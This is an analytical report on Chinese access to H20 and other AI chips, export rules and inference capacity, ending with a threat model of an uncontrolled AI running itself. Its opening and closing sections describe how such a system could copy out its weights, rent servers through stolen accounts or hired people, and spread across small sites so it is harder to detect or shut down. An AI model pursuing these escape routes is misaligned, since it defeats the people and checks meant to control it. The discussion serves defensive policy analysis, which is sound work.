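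A lone agent also loses less to prefill, because the same chips can alternate between processing input and generating output. On two nodes, an agent with a 64K context, 90% of it cached, would need about 0.9 seconds to process the new text and 3 seconds to generate 512 tokens. Prefill would take only about a quarter of its time, because generating a single stream leaves most of the chips' capacity unused.

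One percent of all H20s, or 15,000 chips, could run roughly 12,000 to 80,000 such agents after the deductions above. Each agent would run no faster than it would on a single server, so a large fleet helps only if the system can divide its work among many copies.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a closed one would first have to be copied from its developer's servers. Copying a model the size of V4-Pro means moving more than 0.8 TB, which takes about two hours over a one-gigabit connection and gives the developer a chance to notice. The system also needs suitable hardware. Large Chinese companies placed the biggest known H20 orders, so many of these chips are probably in data centers with their own staff and security.

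Cost is a much smaller obstacle for one server than for a fleet. At $0.80 an hour per H20, the rental price StepFun used, renting eight chips for a year costs about $56,000, and renting 15,000 costs about $105 million.

Larger fleets are also more likely to be detected. Epoch estimates that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, so eight H20s would need about 6 kilowatts, while 15,000 would need about 12 megawatts and a sizable data center. A cloud company might not look closely at a customer renting one server, but would probably want to know who was renting 15,000 chips. But even large customers can be hard for outsiders to spot. Before the November 2026 rule, ChinaTalk described controls on remote access as weak or nonexistent, and none of the four major US cloud providers would tell it how much of their computing power served Chinese companies.

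Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which shows that governments can lose track of hardware on a large scale. But people did the smuggling, using companies, warehouses and personal contacts, so it is weak evidence of what an AI system could manage alone. A data center's operator can also switch off an AI system once they discover it, so a system at one large site is more vulnerable than one spread across many small sites.

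**Links between sites** limit how far a system could spread out. Chips that share a model like R1 in the tensor-parallel layout exchange data about 122 times per token. If the chips were at sites 10 milliseconds apart, those exchanges alone would take 1.2 seconds per token. Splitting the model by layers between two sites would need only one trip each way, adding about 20 milliseconds per pass. Separate copies of the model only have to send each other text, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. A system could therefore coordinate copies at many sites, but to run them at full speed, each site would need enough memory for a whole model.

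## Whether the rules leave inference capacity available

If 16 H20s can run a 1.6-trillion-parameter model for 256 users, export rules built around training performance may have missed much of what they were meant to prevent. The argument has four steps:

1. The published limits count a chip's arithmetic.
2. A model's writing speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.
3. Chips within the limits can therefore run leading models well.
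4. So the rules leave inference capacity available to the countries they restrict.

While NVIDIA could still sell the H20 to China without a license, IFP made a similar argument, and so did Somala in *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Both called the chip a gap in the rules and asked the US government to close it.

### Limits on arithmetic and limits on bandwidth

The list of controlled chips is still based only on arithmetic performance, but the April 2025 letters to chipmakers added a memory bandwidth limit for sales to China. NVIDIA's RTX 6000D, designed to stay just under the reported limit, has about a third of the H20's bandwidth. A buyer would need about three of them to read a model's weights as fast as one H20 does. So a bandwidth limit reduces the inference capacity of each new chip.

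IFP had suggested two ways to write such a limit into the rules. One would restrict any data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that already needs a license when sold separately. This would cover even the V100, whose memory stacks each provide about 225 GB/s from roughly 92 square millimeters, above the limit of 2 GB/s per square millimeter. But it would miss the RTX 6000D, which uses ordinary graphics memory. The other would add total bandwidth to the list as a third measure. This would cover every type of memory, but manufacturers could design chips to fall just below the threshold.

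Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in July 2025, pointed out that no published rule had followed the letters. The January 2026 rule sets a bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 GB/s for case-by-case review. The H200 falls under that ceiling, though it has more than three times the bandwidth that reportedly triggers the license requirement.

### How far bandwidth decides the speed

Chips use only about 10% of their arithmetic speed while generating text, compared with 30–50% in training, which Somala cites as evidence that bandwidth is important. He adds that arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years and bandwidth only 1.6-fold. If so, each new generation of chips uses a smaller share of its arithmetic speed to generate text, and old chips stay useful for inference longer than for training.

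The specifications only partly support this. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit speed rose 3.2-fold and memory bandwidth 1.6-fold. From the H100 to the B300, the two rose about equally, 2.3-fold and 2.4-fold. The 96 GB H20's one advantage over the H100 was its higher bandwidth, but the B300 has twice the bandwidth of the H20.

Somala acknowledges that DeepSeek's compressed attention shrinks the KV cache by more than 90%, so chips wait less for data and newer chips pull further ahead on short and medium contexts. He expects bandwidth to become the limit again when contexts are very long. That is doubtful for the H20, at least in the expert-parallel layout, because DeepSeek's attention does enough computation per byte to stay well above the chip's ridge point at any context length. But long contexts also use up memory capacity, and the H20 does well on that measure.

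Prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt, is the bigger exception. If a tenth of an agent's text is new at each step, an H20 fleet uses about nine-tenths of its chips for prefill, which depends on arithmetic. The arithmetic limits therefore restrict inference more than the four-step argument implies.

### How well the permitted chips perform

A model gives answers of the same quality on a weaker chip, such as an H20, as on a GB300 if the weights and number formats are the same. The chips differ in speed, cost and the number of users they can serve.

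Somala estimates that a chip one generation old delivers 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance. In the DeepSeek-R1 tests, the A100's writing speed was 76% of the newer chips' for one user with a short prompt, but only 43% for 32 users. Compared with a GB300 rack, an H20 delivers about a seventh of the decode output and an even smaller share of a complete service. Somala's estimate fits lightly loaded machines one generation apart but is much too high for a busy service competing with the newest systems.

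Lower prices offset some of the older chips' disadvantage. IFP estimated in December 2025 that H200s nearly match Blackwell chips in performance per dollar on many inference jobs, and trail by up to five times on the jobs that suit Blackwell best. NVIDIA's advertised 30-fold advantage was per chip and compared a 4-bit model on Blackwell with an 8-bit one on the H200. IFP's upper estimate now looks too low for fast services. SemiAnalysis later measured a 55-fold gap per chip between the H100 and a GB200 rack, which would still be about 18-fold per dollar if the newer chip cost three times as much.

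Somala also argues that efficient models can make up for missing hardware. By his calculation, with one-fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. The efficiency figure rests on DeepSeek-R1 being about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. That is also the ratio of the two companies' list prices at the time, which include profit margins. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and methods, so American companies can run the same model on better chips. Its efficiency therefore raises both countries' inference capacity and does little to change the ratio between them.

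Access to models is a separate constraint. A Chinese operator with enough H20s can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not a closed American model whose weights remain on its developer's servers.

### Inference as part of training

Companies now also use inference to train models. In **reinforcement learning**, the model uses ordinary inference to write many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. IFP notes that developers also use inference chips to generate synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train another.

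The measured speeds for DeepSeek-R1 and V3 roughly indicate how long generating text takes. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it, because training also requires a backward pass through the model.

| Tokens per second per chip | H20 | H100 or H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, measured | 2,060 | 6,290 |
| Learning, estimated at a third of that | 690 | 2,100 |
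| Writing, measured at about 21 tokens/s per user | 675 | 1,850 |
| Share of time spent writing | 51% | 53% |

Somala's utilization figures give a similar result. If generating a token takes two operations per weight at 10% of peak speed, and training on it takes six at 30–50%, then generation takes 50–63% of the total time.

Both estimates assume that the developer trains the model exactly once on each token the model generates. The share spent on generation is higher if the developer discards many attempts, and lower if the developer trains on each one several times. Long reasoning also slows generation.

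An owner could therefore use H20s to generate the attempts and a smaller cluster of stronger chips to train on them. The two groups would exchange text and updated weights, which requires much less traffic than splitting every training step between them. This weakens a policy that permits inference chips on the grounds that they train models slowly. But the owner would still need strong chips for that training and for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text.

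Some evidence suggests that H20s have been used for training as well as inference. IFP infers from Tencent's reports that the company may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculates that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to stay below the supercomputer threshold.

Somala expects inference to matter even more as AI agents take over AI research, since more capacity allows more agents to work at once. He acknowledges that the agents' experiments also need training compute. The owner of an H20 fleet could therefore generate many ideas but lack the stronger chips needed to test them.

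### What has happened to new sales

H20 deliveries nearly stopped after the US began requiring export licenses in April 2025, and they stayed low even after it began granting them in August. In December 2025, IFP reported that Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D in the preceding months. Both governments held sales down that year, so the drop in deliveries doesn't show how much the bandwidth limit achieved on its own.

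McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Later orders fit that explanation. IFP says Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. NVIDIA reportedly had 700,000 in stock at the time.

Few of those chips arrived. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That is about 94,000 H200s at the average price used earlier. Including the previous quarter's sales, the total is at most 130,000 chips. These add only about 10% to the combined memory bandwidth of all H20s delivered but nearly 60% to their combined arithmetic speed, so they would be most useful for reading prompts and for training.

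On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, has since returned as chief executive, but there was no public sign by early December that shipments had resumed. Kress's statement did not change the January licensing policy, so shipments could resume without a new rule.

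None of this affects chips already in data centers. If Epoch AI's assumption about lifespans holds, about two-thirds of the H20s will still work at the end of 2028, and a little under half at the end of 2029. Somala warned in *Ban the H20* that controls on inference hardware would take longer to have an effect than controls on training hardware, because operators can keep using older chips for inference, which was a good reason to act early. Most of the H20s delivered to date reached buyers before the letters went out.

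### Chips from other sources

Chinese companies can also use domestic chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. In a 2025 paper, Huawei's engineers reported that each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 while keeping the time per token below 50 milliseconds. This is 2.9 times what Ant Group got from an H20 under the same limit. Huawei was testing its own product, but the result suggests that a 910C can be a good inference chip.

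The main constraint is how many chips Huawei can make. McGuire calculates that even under very generous assumptions, including 800,000 chips in 2025, Huawei would produce only 5% as much total computing power as NVIDIA that year, falling to 2% in 2027. He expects fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable NVIDIA racks.

These percentages are based on arithmetic performance. McGuire's assumptions still put Huawei at only about 8% of NVIDIA's 2025 output by memory bandwidth. But 5,000 CloudMatrix systems would contain 1.9 million chips, more than all the H20s NVIDIA delivered. So Huawei can supply enough capacity to run many copies of a large model even if it is far behind NVIDIA.

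Smuggling is another source of capacity. Nanos and colleagues report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Servers that pass through a third country create a gap because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first sends the server. Legal trade also creates this gap, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had average values of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI hardware. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the NVIDIA CEO told senators in December that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips. He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the rules.

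The table compares these sources by how much text their chips could generate running DeepSeek-R1 in a busy service. It assumes that the smuggled chips are H100s, that the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centers, and that an H200 performs like an H800. The Huawei row uses McGuire's middle projection.

| Source of chips in China | Chips (millions) | Decode output (millions of H20 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
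| H20s delivered | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| H200s sold under license | up to 0.13 | up to 0.35 |
| Huawei 910Cs, 2025–2026 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Restricted NVIDIA chips | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Any of these rows could be off by a factor of two or more. The US Commerce Department, for example, expected only half as many Chinese AI chips in 2025 as McGuire assumes for Huawei. Still, the H20 probably provides a minority of China's inference capacity. A bandwidth limit in 2023 would have kept most H20s out of China but would not have affected smuggling or Huawei's production.

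Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, a practice the November 2026 rule restricts. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that NVIDIA told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of their article, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule.

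The summary also says that Chinese labs may shift to training at home and running inference overseas, though the disruption so far doesn't show that any lab has done so. The shift is plausible because a lab can divide inference among small sites much more easily than training. About 750 H200s fit under the threshold, enough to serve tens of thousands of users at the speeds DeepSeek reported for its H800s.

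But the rule counts sites as one if they balance workloads between them. An inference provider that sends each user to whichever site has free chips might therefore have to count all its sites together. It could avoid this by running each site as a separate service, but then chips could sit idle at one site while users wait at another.

### The case for selling and the case against

NVIDIA and the Trump administration argue that refusing to sell chips to China would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim of the H20 licenses was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning NVIDIA's chips and the software written for them. Huang called conceding the market "a disservice to our country" in an April 2026 interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

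For this to work, American chips have to take sales away from Huawei. IFP and McGuire think they would mostly add to China's total chip supply, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. When factories are at full capacity, sales to China also displace production for other customers. IFP later estimated that each H200 exported displaces production of B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance.

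Dependence on NVIDIA may also be weaker for inference than for training. Researchers developing new models use a wide range of NVIDIA software, but a company serving one popular model mainly needs good code for that model, such as the code Huawei wrote for DeepSeek-R1.

Rhodium Group calls the administration's approach a "sliding scale", in which the US permits better chips as Chinese ones improve. The alternative, "freeze-in-place", holds the limit fixed so that the American lead grows. Rhodium warns that the sliding scale gives Beijing another reason to support Chinese chipmakers, because better Chinese chips would lead Washington to relax its limits. Chinese companies would buy American chips while they could and keep investing in Huawei's.

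Allowing H200 sales went further than a sliding scale would justify. According to McGuire, Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip better than the H200 until late 2027, so the sales offered Chinese buyers something Huawei couldn't. That helps NVIDIA, but it is hard to defend the sales as matching a competitor.

Rhodium also argues that inference capacity matters for national security. Beijing wants to deploy AI throughout the economy, particularly in manufacturing and logistics, and that takes a lot of inference. On this view, the rules can be worth keeping even if China can already run every open model, because they limit how many factories, companies and researchers can use those models at once.

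Huang has argued the opposite, that China can simply combine four or ten times as many weaker chips because it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that computing power for training and for inference isn't interchangeable. But Huang is partly right about inference, since separate groups of slow chips can serve separate users. His argument then depends on whether China can get enough chips, which plentiful energy doesn't ensure.

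Some critics would limit China's total computing capacity instead of the performance of each chip. ChinaTalk describes a proposal by John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, to cap that capacity at 10% of the American total, taking memory and network bandwidth into account. A cap would address large purchases of chips that each fall below the current limits. But officials would have to know how much capacity China already has, and estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by a factor of five. They would also have to agree on a unit, since the H20 stock is equivalent to about eight times as many H100s when measured by memory bandwidth as when measured by arithmetic speed.

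### Keeping chips from an uncontrolled AI

Export rules determine which countries and companies may receive chips or rent large numbers of them. They generally do not govern what software runs on chips in permitted places, where most of the world's A100s are located.

The remote-access rule applies to computing power for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so it doesn't fit an AI system acting alone, which has no headquarters. Eight H200s, enough to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 4-bit experts, are about 1% of the rule's threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights. That classification could have restricted a company's transfer of weights abroad, but an AI system copying itself would not have applied for a license.

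Denying inference to such a system would require other measures:

- **Keeping the weights in.** A developer could limit how much data leaves each server. A node of eight H20s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes less than 20 kilobytes of text per second. At that rate, copying the model's 0.8 TB through one node would take about 16 months. But a system with access to 1,000 nodes could do it in 12 hours, and compressing the weights further would shorten that. The limit also does nothing about models that anyone can download, or about a system that runs unauthorized copies inside its developer's own data center.

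- **Checking every cloud customer.** Providers would have to verify who is renting even a single server, because one is enough for a large model. This would be expensive and intrusive for millions of ordinary customers. An AI system could still use a stolen account, pay a person to rent the server, or choose a provider in a country without such checks.

- **Inspecting what runs.** A provider could look for large models that a customer has not declared. But an unauthorized copy of an open model looks much like a legitimate one, since both read the same weights and write similar amounts of text. Telling them apart may require access to the text itself, which many companies would refuse to give.

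- **Tracking the chips.** IFP wants chips to confirm which country they are in by answering signals from known locations. The delay in the reply shows how far away the chip could be. IFP says this needs no new hardware, but owners of old chips would have to cooperate. Rhodium describes support in Washington for physical audits instead. Either method can reveal that a chip has moved to the wrong country, but neither shows that an AI system has taken over a server in the right one.

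- **Switching chips off remotely.** A shutdown mechanism in the hardware could stop a system after someone found it. Attackers could use the same mechanism against hospitals or power companies, and foreign buyers would have reason to avoid chips that another government could disable. Investigators would also need to find every copy, or the remaining ones could start new copies elsewhere.

- **Releasing fewer open models.** Developers could keep the weights of dangerous models private, which would force an AI system to steal them. They can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and a restriction in one country would not bind developers in another. It would also take away tools that outside researchers use to study how these systems fail.
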